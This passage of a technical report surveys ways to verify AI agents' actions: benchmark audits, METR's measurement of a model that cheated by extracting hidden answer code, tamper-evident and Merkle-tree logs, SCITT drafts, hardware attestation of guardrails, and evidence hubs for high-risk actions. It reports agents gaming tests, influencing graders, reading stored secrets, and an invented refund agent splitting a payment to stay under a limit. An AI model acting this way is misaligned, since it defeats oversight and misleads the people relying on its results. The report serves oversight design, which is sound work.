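The 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that did flawless work but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning included details from the software's release notes that weren't in the problem description. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or from having seen more of the answers.

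The audit examined problems that a model had often failed, so it was good at finding tests that reject correct work but less suited to finding tests that accept bad work. A later audit, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI had recommended in February. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of its 731 tasks (27.4%) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass.

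OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so if about 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must have come from broken tasks.

The invented retailer can measure *s* and *t* for its code checks as well as its judge. A check that required every refund to go to the original card would wrongly fail a refund to a new card after the old one had expired. A check that looked only for a "refund issued" status would pass the agent's two payments of $350. Experts need to review decisions the check passed as well as those it failed to find both kinds of error.

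### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even with reliable facts about every run, the result can depend on how the scorer counts them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

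METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had run on the same software. Its estimate depended on how it treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
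|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model did the work as instructed, but may understate what it could have done honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it may not have been able to solve. Discarding runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considered none of the three resulting figures robust and relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge the model's abilities.

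The same choice arises with refunds. Suppose that in 100 test cases, the invented agent reaches the right result by the required procedure in 70, reaches it but skips a required check in 20, and gets 10 wrong. Its score is 70% if the retailer counts shortcuts as failures, 90% if it counts them as successes, and 87.5% if it excludes them from the count. The first rule suits a decision about release, because the retailer wouldn't accept those shortcuts with real money. The results should also list the 20 shortcuts separately, since the remedy for them may be a stricter pre-action check rather than a better model.

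Agents have also tried to influence their graders, so a judge should treat an agent's text as evidence, not as instructions. Before it sees any results, the retailer should set its rules for scoring shortcuts, unclear cases and attempts to influence the judge. Otherwise, a team that wants to release version 3.3 could choose the rule that gives that version a score of 90%.

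## Making the record tamper-evident and timestamped

Scores, alerts and investigations all depend on a record that the operator keeps and could change. Someone at the invented retailer could hide the size of the mistaken refund by changing $480 to $48 in the log. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect that edit, though it doesn't prevent it. How much they can detect depends on who holds the keys, who keeps earlier copies and whether anyone checks.

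### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, but even a small change to the input, such as changing $480 to $48, gives a completely different one. Nobody has found a practical way to make two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of an entry's hash can therefore check whether the entry has changed by computing the hash again and comparing the two. A hash stored beside the entry gives little protection, because whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too.

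A digital signature links data to the holder of a private key. The holder keeps this key secret but can give anyone the matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from a log entry, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the entry. If the retailer signs every entry, an employee without the private key can't change $480 to $48 without invalidating the signature. But the employee could delete the whole entry without invalidating the signatures on the others. Someone with the private key could also replace the original with a signed entry for $48.

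A hash chain exposes the deletion by making each entry's hash depend on the one before:

chain hash of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, chain hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the example log has eight entries and the $480 refund is entry five. Editing or removing that entry changes the fifth chain hash and every hash after it. Swapping two entries also breaks the chain. However, someone could cut off the most recent entries without being detected, because a log that ends at entry four is still a valid chain.

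The chain also doesn't protect against an operator that controls both the log and the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose product keeps a signed hash chain, acknowledge that such an operator could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export could show that the two versions differ. An outsider could therefore trust the retailer's chain to show that no ordinary employee had altered the log, but not that the retailer itself hadn't.

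Signing can also slow an agent down, because each entry has to wait for the previous one. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if a system extends the signed chain before it answers each request, requests queue up and the slowest become much slower. The system can instead save the decision, answer the agent and sign shortly afterwards. They treat delaying the signature as a security decision, because an intruder could alter the saved entry undetected until the system signs it.

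### A Merkle tree with eight entries

Checking one old entry in a long chain is laborious because a person who has only the latest chain hash also needs the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree reduces the work by combining hashes in pairs. For the retailer's log, the software hashes the eight entries to get L1 to L8. It hashes L1 and L2 together to get H12, and does the same with the other pairs to get H34, H56 and H78. It then combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and H56 with H78 to get H5678. Finally, it combines those two into a single hash, the root.

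If someone changes entry five from $480 to $48, L5 changes, and so do H56, H5678 and the root. Anyone who kept the old root, a single 32-byte value, can therefore detect a change anywhere in the log.

An auditor who has the root can also check that entry five belongs to the log without seeing the other seven entries. The retailer sends the entry and the hashes L6, H78 and H1234.

| Auditor starts with | Hash from the retailer | Auditor computes |
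|---|---|---|
| L5, the hash of entry five | L6 | H56 |
| H56 | H78 | H5678 |
| H5678 | H1234 | The root |

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, the entry is in the log exactly as the retailer sent it. An entry that showed $48 would give a different result.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. At 10,000 tool calls a day, the refund agent would fill a log that size in about 105 days. Proving that the first entry belonged to a simple chain of the same length would take more than a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes.

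The tree also lets the retailer give a short proof that it has only added to the log. An auditor who kept H1234 when the log had four entries needs only H5678 to compute the eight-entry root. If the result matches the retailer's current root, the first four entries haven't changed. But if nobody outside the retailer has an old root, the retailer can edit entry five, rebuild the tree and sign the new root.

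### Publishing the root and timestamping it

The retailer can give up that power by sending each root to a party it doesn't control, such as its bank. The bank stores 32 bytes for each root and learns nothing about customers. If the retailer later edits, removes or reorders any entry under a root, or cuts off the end of the log it covers, the log will no longer match the bank's copy of that root. This holds even though the retailer still has all its signing keys.

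Publishing a root protects only the entries it covers. Suppose the retailer publishes a root every hour, at 14:00 and again at 15:00. The agent pays the $480 at 14:03, which leaves the retailer 57 minutes to change the entry before the next root is published. At 14:40 someone changes it to $48, rebuilds the tree and signs it. The 15:00 root then covers only the altered entry, so every later proof succeeds.

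If the agent's calls were spread evenly through the day, someone could still rewrite the records of about 417 calls, including 42 refund decisions, just before each hourly root is published. Publishing a root every minute would cut this to about seven calls. Even immediate publication wouldn't help if an entry was false when first written.

An independent timestamp shows that a root existed by a given time. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001), the internet standard RFC 3161, describes an authority that issues these timestamps. The retailer sends the authority a hash, and the authority returns a token, which is a signed statement containing the hash and the time. The authority doesn't need to see the data. The standard also allows an organisation to run its own authority for internal purposes. A buyer should therefore ask who runs it, because a retailer that controlled the authority's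 clock and key could issue a token with any time it liked.

A token dated 15:00 proves that the root existed by 15:00, if the authority's clock and key were sound. The root depends on every entry, so entry five must have existed by then too. The token does not prove that the retailer paid the customer at 14:03, that it wrote the entry at 14:03 or that the entry is true. If the retailer invented a September refund in December, it could still get a valid token for that entry, dated December.

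The retailer can also show that an entry was added to the log after a certain time. If it places the 14:00 token in the log and chains later entries to it, those entries must have been added after 14:00, because nobody could have had the signed token earlier. The 15:00 token then narrows the time to between 14:00 and 15:00. Both tokens date only the record, so the retailer still needs the payment provider's own time for the transaction.

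### From audited logs to SCITT

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree-based log designed on the assumption that its keeper might be dishonest. Auditors challenge the keeper to prove that particular entries are still present and that the log agrees with what the auditors saw before. The design protects events recorded before the keeper turned dishonest, and it relies on clients to submit events honestly.

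In tests, Crosby and Wallach recorded more than 1,750 events a second and performed more than 8,000 audits a second. At that recording speed, the log could store a day of the refund agent's calls in under six seconds. Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a business like the invented retailer, which would probably have more trouble finding someone to do the audits.

Certificate Transparency uses such trees, as Nordberg noted on a cryptography mailing list in *Auditable logs?* (2014). Websites identify themselves with certificates, and a wrongly issued certificate can let an impostor pose as a bank. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes certificate logs that anyone can monitor. A log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepts, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. According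 to the standard, failure to provide the proof is evidence that the log is operating incorrectly. The check can happen later, so a slow network doesn't delay visitors to the website.

Agent logs lack some of the conditions that help Certificate Transparency work. A bank has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its name, and it can read the logs. The invented retailer's log contains confidential business information, and few outsiders have both access to it and a reason to read it. The retailer would probably have to appoint and pay an auditor, which would make the auditor less independent.

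The IETF's work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) extends the idea beyond certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the design and became a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its registration policy, adds the statement to a log and returns a signed proof that the log contains it. SCITT's term for this proof is also "receipt", but it proves registration, whereas the receipts in the refund example record an action and the decision behind it. In one of the standard's examples, the proof for the last entry in a log of eight contains three hashes.

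The service must also log its registration policy, so an auditor can check whether it followed the rules in force at the time. For simplicity, Birkholz and colleagues limit their use cases to the supply of software, although the design suits other subjects. They warn that registration proves only that an issuer made a statement, which may still be false. The order of the log may also differ from the order in which issuers signed their statements.

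In late November 2026, the status page of the IETF working group *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the architecture as the group's only published standard. A standard interface for transparency services was with the editors before publication, and a format for proofs was due for a decision on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents. Fifteen have "agent" in the title, including one its author has discontinued, and none of the 15 is a working-group document. Anyone can submit such a draft, so their number indicates interest rather than agreement.

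The drafts differ in what they claim to prove. *Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) separates whether an action was permitted from what the agent actually did, and aims to record the latter, including actions that someone stopped. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) promises only a record of what an agent "was recorded as doing". Toraman's wording is more accurate, because a log can preserve only what the recording software wrote. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) compares several rival formats, some of which are simple chains that a reader can recompute, while others depend on a transparency service or an independent custodian. The drafts may change or expire, so the retailer could reasonably keep entries in its own format for now and publish their hashes.

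In the April version of *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs a record of each significant action, and an independent custodian keeps the log. The custodian must have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. Under the draft, the guarantees are void if one organisation does both jobs.

The custodian must also reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after the operator captured it. The retailer supplies the capture time, so this rule cuts its time for rewriting an entry from 57 minutes to five only if it reports that time honestly. It could instead rewrite the 14:03 refund at 16:00 and claim to have captured it then. The long gap between the action and its capture would look suspicious. If the retailer also changed the time of the action, the entry would disagree with the payment provider's record.

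### Missing entries and conflicting logs

Hashes and signatures protect only entries that exist. Sequence numbers help expose deletions, because a log that jumps from four to six is missing an entry. Emirdag requires the custodian to check the numbers and argues that a gap would be evidence of suppression even if someone had compromised the recording software. But a gap appears only if the entry received a number before it disappeared. If the software never recorded the refund, the next action would become entry five and leave no gap.

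A better remedy is to compare the log with a list that someone else keeps, as in the retailer's nightly check against the payment provider. This works for payments, but not for actions that no outsider records, such as reading a customer's file. The payment provider could go further and refuse any refund without proof of registration. Birkholz and colleagues similarly advise readers not to accept statements that lack a receipt from a service they trust. The drawback is that an outage at the log would stop refunds.

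An export can also leave out entries that are in the log. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that every record in an export can pass verification even when other records are missing. An export should therefore state the period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine this, it should report "not complete". Oswal and Cadeddu made the mistake of defaulting to "complete" in their own product, and later corrected it.

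An operator could also keep two conflicting logs. Suppose the retailer shows its bank a log with the $480 refund and shows a tax inspector one with $48. Each log has valid signatures and a consistent tree, so neither reader can detect the problem alone. If they compare roots for the same hour and find two different ones, both signed by the retailer, they have strong evidence of deception. The bank and the inspector may never compare roots, but publishing all roots in one public place makes comparison much easier.

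An independent log makes a second version of the record harder to maintain, but it adds another party that readers have to trust. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian could collude to invent, change or suppress records, and that readers who relied only on that custodian would not notice. The retailer could register each entry with several services, as Birkholz and colleagues allow. Someone would then have to corrupt all the services to hide a change from readers who checked every proof, but the retailer could still submit a false entry to all of them.

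These remedies depend on checks that actually run. A verifier in Oswal and Cadeddu's system checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. Its report reflected only the absence of errors, and disconnected software produces no errors either. The retailer could test its verifier every week with a copy of the log in which entry five shows $48. If the verifier raises no alarm, it is broken.

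### Stolen signing keys

A thief with the retailer's private key can sign false entries that look genuine. Entries under an already published root remain protected, because the thief can't change the bank's copy. Emirdag requires operators to keep signing keys in a hardware security module (a device that signs data without revealing the key) or similarly protected storage. They must also replace keys at least once a year and log each replacement.

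The device prevents a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls the software that requests signatures can still get a false entry signed. The refund agent should therefore have no access to the key or the signing service. This is a practical concern, since agents read stored secrets in OpenAI's July incident.

Once the retailer discovers that its key was stolen, it has to revoke it, which could put all its earlier signatures in doubt. Timestamps can keep many of them usable. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Pinkas, 2009), a draft revision of the 2001 standard, explains that a timestamp token can show that a message was signed before the revocation, so readers can still verify the signature.

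This works less well when the theft goes unnoticed. Suppose someone steals the key on Monday and the retailer revokes it on Friday. A false entry made on Wednesday could have a genuine timestamp from before the revocation. The retailer would have to compare every entry since Monday with the payment provider's list, and it may not know the theft happened on Monday.

A transparency service has the same problem with its own key. Birkholz and colleagues allow it to roll the log back to a point before the compromise and issue new proofs with a new key. To choose that point, the service must know roughly when the compromise began. A rollback also removes honest entries made after that point, so their issuers would need to register them again.

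### Deletion duties

A log that nobody can alter may conflict with privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, people can in some circumstances require a company to erase their personal data, but removing an entry would break the log. The usual remedy is to keep personal data in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the log. Birkholz and colleagues allow issuers to sign a hash when a statement is too sensitive to send. The retailer could then delete a customer's messages without affecting the tree, although it could no longer prove what the customer had written.

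A plain hash may not hide short or predictable data. A refund of up to $500 has only 50,000 possible amounts in whole cents, so a computer could hash them all in well under a second and find the one that matches. Emirdag's redaction method keeps the SHA-256 hash of the original value, which leaves amounts and dates open to this attack.

The retailer can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it. It would store the random value with the personal data and delete both together, after which nobody could test a guess.

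The entry's time and position would remain in the log, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that such information can reveal patterns of activity. The law may still treat the remaining hash as personal data in some cases. The retailer should get legal advice before it publishes anything, because it can't withdraw a hash from a log that others have copied.

### AgentBound's receipts

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (June 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that puts a governance service between an agent and its tools. The service checks the agent's authorisation, the owner's rules for the agent's behaviour, and a description of the action's effects from the website or company that will carry it out. If these lead to different verdicts, the service applies the strictest. In the paper's example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its authorisation permits the launch,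 but the owner's rules require a review, so the service refers the request to a person.

The receipt contains the action, the versions of the rules, each verdict, the final decision and two signatures. It also includes a hash of the owner's rules, so nobody can later substitute a different text under the same version number. Because the agent signs first, the service can't later invent a request in the agent's name. That protection disappears if one organisation controls both keys. For example, if the retailer ran both the refund agent and the service, two signatures would give a court little more evidence than one.

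An outsider can check the signatures, retrieve the rules that the receipt identifies and rerun the decision. For the $480 refund, policy version 7 checked only the amount, so the replay would confirm that the payment was allowed. A replay exposes a mistake only if the recorded decision broke the rules. For example, if the rules had included the 30-day limit and the receipt had recorded the return on day 47, the replay would have rejected a payment that the service had approved.

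Replay also requires a decision procedure that gives the same answer every time. AgentBound's procedure is designed to do this, but a language model used as a pre-action check may answer differently when replayed. The judge in Mohammadi's refund study, for example, changed many of its verdicts after a software update. The retailer would therefore need to preserve the model's original answer. An outsider could then verify that the answer was unaltered, but might not be able to reproduce it.

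The service creates the receipt as soon as it has evaluated the rules, so the receipt is better evidence that a payment was permitted than that it was made. AgentBound assumes that the keys are safe, that every receipt reaches a tamper-evident log and that the agent has no other route to its tools. The operator has to provide those protections separately.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* reports no measurements of overhead or effectiveness. It defines tests of correct decisions, missed violations, receipt verification and delay, but leaves the results to a later release. Storage is unlikely to be a problem. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes, so two signatures on each of the refund agent's 10,000 daily calls would add about 1.3 megabytes a day. The delay is harder to predict, and Oswal and Cadeddu give no figure for their system either. The retailer should measure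 the delay during its busiest hour, when requests are most likely to queue.

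## Proving which software ran and that an action's conditions were met

A tamper-evident log can't show whether approved software wrote its entries. Suppose the invented retailer switched off its pre-action check but kept signing receipts that said the check had approved every refund. The log would be intact and the signatures valid. Remote attestation makes this deception harder because the computer's hardware reports which software it loaded. Attestation can also block an action until independent sources have signed statements that its conditions are met.

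### How hardware reports what it loaded

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) distinguishes the attester, which provides evidence about itself, from the verifier, which appraises that evidence, and the relying party, which acts on the result. In the refund example, the retailer's server would be the attester, and a security firm that the payment provider trusts could be the verifier. The payment provider would be the relying party, and it could refuse refunds from any server that had not proved it was running the approved check.

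The evidence is mainly measurements, which are hashes of the software. A computer starts in layers, and each layer measures the next before starting it. Code in permanent memory measures the program that loads the operating system, that program measures the operating system's core, and the chain can continue up to the pre-action check. The hardware signs the measurements with a key that the retailer can't extract.

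The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes it expects from approved software. It also needs assurance that the hardware measures correctly, which the manufacturer provides in an endorsement, such as a certificate for the chip's signing key. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer about the bottom layer because no earlier layer measures it.

The result can reach the payment provider in two ways. In the "passport" model, the retailer's server gets a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its evidence to the payment provider, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport is convenient to reuse, but it can go out of date. If the server obtained one at 09:00 and someone restarted it with different software at noon, the passport would not show what was running when the agent paid $480 at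 14:03. The payment provider could instead send a random number and require the hardware to include it in a new signed report.

Measuring software as it loads doesn't stop someone from changing it in memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, makes such changes much harder. The processor isolates and encrypts part of its memory so that even the host's operating system can't read or alter it. But an enclave covers only what runs inside it. If the refund agent passed a question to a sub-agent on an ordinary server, the main server's evidence would not cover the answer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of this hardware, lists security across chains of agents among the extra needs of agent systems, along with fresh evidence and protected long-term memory.

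### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets customers check whether an agent's developer runs the safety check, or guardrail, it advertises (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). A wrapper program contains the guardrail, whose code is public, and controls everything that enters or leaves the agent. The enclave measures the wrapper and then loads the developer's private agent into it. For each reply, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the customer's message and the reply. A customer can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the signed one.

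The researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the reply 100 times. Verification failed every time, as expected when the hashes and signatures are sound. Replies took 25% to 38% longer to generate than on an ordinary server. Producing the signed report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, about $4.60 a day compared with $0.25, mainly because an enclave needs more memory.

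The guardrail was much weaker than the proof that it had run. On a set of real chat messages, it caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. A customer could therefore have valid proof that the guardrail checked a reply it should have blocked. A dishonest developer could also study the public guardrail and find wordings that get past it. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

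In these experiments, the guardrail was a language model that the wrapper reached through an outside company's service. The hardware measured the code that called the model but not the model itself, so the customer had to trust that company to run the right one. The hardware did not measure the agent either. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest letting developers load only written instructions, not executable code.

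*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), another survey, points out that a verifier has to know what the attested code is, which is a problem when the software is private. If the retailer gave its payment provider only the hash of a secret pre-action check, the provider could confirm that the same program ran every day but not that the program checked anything. One remedy is for a language model inside an enclave to inspect the secret code and issue an assessment tied to the code's hash. This keeps the code secret, but the reliability of the assessment depends on the model.

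### An attested monitor and judge

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts the monitor, the judge and the agent's models inside protected hardware. The system is designed for regulators who want to test an agent before release without seeing the developer's model. A planning model reads the user's request and lists the expected tool calls. The monitor then compares each attempted call with this plan, and the judge, a language model, assesses whether any disclosure of personal data complies with European privacy law or US health privacy law. The system records every action and verdict in a hash chain, and one hardware signature covers the whole run. The evidence also includes hashes of the models, which closes the gap in the guardrail experiment.

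The researchers tested the same judge with three agent models on simulated tools.

| Agent's model | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The judge missed none of the unlawful disclosures by two agents but 18.2% of those by the third, even though its hash would have been identical in all three cases. The samples may be small, because the researchers counted only cases in which the agent sent the data. Even so, the table illustrates why a regulator needs a judge's error rates as well as proof that it ran. The error rates are of little use without that proof, because the developer could quietly substitute another judge.

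The comparison with the plan made no errors in the tests, as expected of an exact comparison, because any change to the tool, its arguments or its position in the sequence produces a different hash. But this also makes it inflexible. The invented refund agent doesn't know the amount or the purchase date until it has looked up the order, so a plan fixed beforehand would probably block many proper refunds. Duddu and colleagues accept such blocks in a test before release, where a regulator mainly wants to know how often the agent departs from its plan, but a live refund desk would need looser rules.

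Their evidence also doesn't fully cover one of the system's protections. A tool can do something harmful from within its own code, where the monitor can't observe it. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised operations, and adding restrictions enforced by the operating system raised this to 100%. But the hardware report covers the state of the machine at launch and doesn't directly confirm that the system installed those restrictions for each request, so a regulator can't yet verify them from the report alone. The researchers describe a fix and leave it for future work.

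They also exclude attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine, and they acknowledge recent attacks that read secrets by tapping a machine's memory. This exclusion matters when the retailer owns the server, because the retailer is the party an outsider wants to check. Hosting the server with a cloud company would help, as long as the outsider trusts that company.

### What protected hardware costs

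Duddu and colleagues report an overhead below 1%, or roughly 18 to 53 milliseconds per run. This covers the checks, hashes and signatures, but not the judge model's running time or the overhead of protected hardware, which they estimate at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

Other measurements vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on the kind of hardware KNOX uses. With protection on, users waited 22% and 28% longer for the first word of a reply, and total output fell by 15% and 17% (the paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower figure). The larger model also reached its maximum output with fewer simultaneous users. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with a carefully configured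 system, but 30% to 40% with standard software. *AgenTEE* (2026), which isolates an agent's components on small devices and has them attest to one another, reports less than 5.15%.

The configuration seems to matter at least as much as the chip, so an operator should measure its own system at its busiest. The invented retailer could probably afford even a 40% loss. It would have to buy more computing capacity, but not much, because its agent makes only 1,000 refund decisions a day.

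### Audits that run inside an enclave

Protected hardware can also support evaluation, even when a developer won't hand over its model and an auditor won't reveal its test questions. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A customer can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one tested.

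The prototype produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second because it ran without a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. The enclave therefore multiplied the cost by about 2.2, and most of the remaining difference came from the lack of a graphics processor. The H100 and Blackwell results suggest that newer hardware has removed much of this problem.

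Limited memory also forced the researchers to test a compressed version of the model. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% with a somewhat different set-up. The design lets a developer prove that it compressed a particular model and then present the compressed version's score as an approximation of the original's. This doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike, so a customer who uses the full model should ask for a test of the full model.

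### Evidence required before an action

Remote attestation can't supply facts that an approved check never received, such as the return date of the $480 refund. *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, by Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen, focuses on these missing facts. He argues that institutions have long controlled doctors and financial officers at the moment they act, without monitoring how they think. In his example, a doctor prescribing a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each confirmed by a different authority.

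In his model, the agent can plan as it likes but holds no credentials for designated high-risk actions. A separate service, the hub, controls those. The paper's main example is an agent that wants to release new software to customers:

1. The agent declares its intent to deploy. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent asks each source for a statement. Every statement contains the source's name, the identifier, an expiry time and the facts, and the source signs all of these together.
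3. The hub checks that each signature matches a key it already holds, that each statement carries this request's identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy to the facts. It refuses unless every condition is met.
5. If the policy allows the release, the hub either carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It logs the decision and the evidence.

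Three sources supply the facts:

| Source | Conditions for release |
|---|---|
| Automated test system | All tests passed, and they cover at least 80% of the code |
| Code review system | At least two approvals and no unresolved comments |
| Security scanner | No critical or high-severity vulnerabilities |

In the example, the test system reports that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage. If the code had only one approval, the hub would block the release, however convincingly the agent explained the urgency. The agent couldn't forge the second approval without the review system's key. It also couldn't reuse an approval from last week, because it would carry a different identifier.

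However, the example statement does not identify which version of the code passed, so an agent could obtain test results for one version and release another. To prevent this, the declared intent must specify the version, and all three sources must check that version.

A completed action produces a signed receipt, which a later action can require. In the paper's medical example, the hub won't permit a prescription for a transferred patient until a receipt shows that the agent has released the patient's records. If a condition depends on a calculation, such as a dose, the agent runs approved code and submits an enclave's proof that this code produced the answer. Proof of which software ran then helps show that the action's condition was met.

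### Whether this catches errors that monitoring misses

Salfeld-Nebgen claims that some errors are "structurally inaccessible to the prevailing safety layers". An action may use the right tool with plausible arguments and still be wrong because of a fact missing from the tool call. The $480 refund is an example. The hub would refuse it if the policy included the 30-day limit and required signed purchase and return dates.

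The claim is true of monitors that read only the tool call, but not of monitoring in general. An operator can give a pre-action check the two dates without building the rest of the scheme, much as Anthropic gives auto mode's classifier some trusted facts. The hub is itself a pre-action check as this report defines the term.

The more distinctive benefits are that the facts come from sources other than the agent and that outsiders can check them. A monitor that takes the return date from the agent's account could receive a false one, but the agent can't alter the warehouse's signed statement. The agent also can't bypass the hub, because it has no key for the payment system. An outsider can later verify the signatures and reapply the policy. But if the retailer runs the order system, the warehouse and the hub, the outsider still relies on one company. A collection date signed by a delivery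 firm would be stronger evidence than a date signed by the retailer.

Monitoring also covers actions that the hub doesn't. The hub governs only designated actions, so it would not detect the refund agent reading thousands of customer files unless that action was on the list. Salfeld-Nebgen recommends using both, with ordinary monitoring for everything the agent does and required evidence for a few high-stakes actions.

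### Where required evidence falls short

If the warehouse signed a wrong return date, the hub could approve a late return and still have strong evidence to support the decision. Requiring a second source helps only if that source establishes the date independently. Two systems that copy the date from the same warehouse database would repeat the error.

Facts can also change between the check and the action. A security scan might find nothing at 12:00, and someone might disclose a serious flaw in the software at 12:03. If the scan result expires at 12:05, the hub would still accept it at 12:04. A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but makes the agent collect evidence more often. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking again immediately before the action.

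An agent can split a forbidden goal into permitted steps. The two payments of $350 for the $700 coat would each have valid statements and stay under the $500 limit. The retailer could require the order system to sign the total already refunded, so the second request would show $350 paid and go to a person. This could fail if the agent made both requests at once, because each statement might correctly show that nothing had been paid yet. To prevent this, the hub would have to handle requests for the same order one at a time. The hub also can't detect when an agent requests a permitted action for a bad reason. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this and recommends human review of unusual patterns.

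Each source adds delay and another point of failure. If three sources were each unavailable 0.1% of the time, independently, about 3 in every 1,000 requests would be refused for lack of evidence. The retailer might tolerate three delayed refunds a day, but a hospital would need an emergency procedure for urgent prescriptions. Salfeld-Nebgen considers these drawbacks acceptable for high-stakes actions but possibly excessive for routine ones.

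He has published a proof of concept but reports no measurements of delay, reliability or errors prevented. The case for the model therefore depends on its logic and on the institutions it imitates. He notes that several other groups published closely related designs in 2026, which suggests the idea is plausible but doesn't test it.

### Binding permission, action and record together

*Proof of Execution*, by James Rhodes and George Kang of the company AlphaBitCore, starts from a different weakness. An operator may hold a valid permission, a valid log and a payment confirmation that don't belong together. Their system combines them in one record with three parts: a contract that sets out what the agent may do and for how long, a signed sequence of events, and the inputs needed to replay the run. A validator issues a certificate only if the record is well formed and passes five checks:

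- The run began with an approval under a contract that was valid and unrevoked at the time.
- Every action with an outside effect has its own approval, and the action stays within it.
- Nothing with an outside effect follows from a refused request.
- The events form an unbroken hash chain with valid signatures.
- The stated software versions, policy and inputs match those saved for replay.

For instance, if the system refused a refund and the record then showed a payment resulting from that request, the third check would fail. If the payment never entered the record, all five checks could pass. Rhodes and Kang try to prevent this by giving only one component the credentials to change anything. That component must have the event sealed in the log before it acts. As long as nobody else obtains the credentials, every payment leaves an entry. But a crash just after sealing would leave an entry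 for a payment that never went out, so the retailer would still need the payment provider's confirmation.

They also prove a limit on how often a run that broke the rules could pass, provided the signing keys remain safe:

chance of a false pass ≤ *c* + *m* + *u* + *t*

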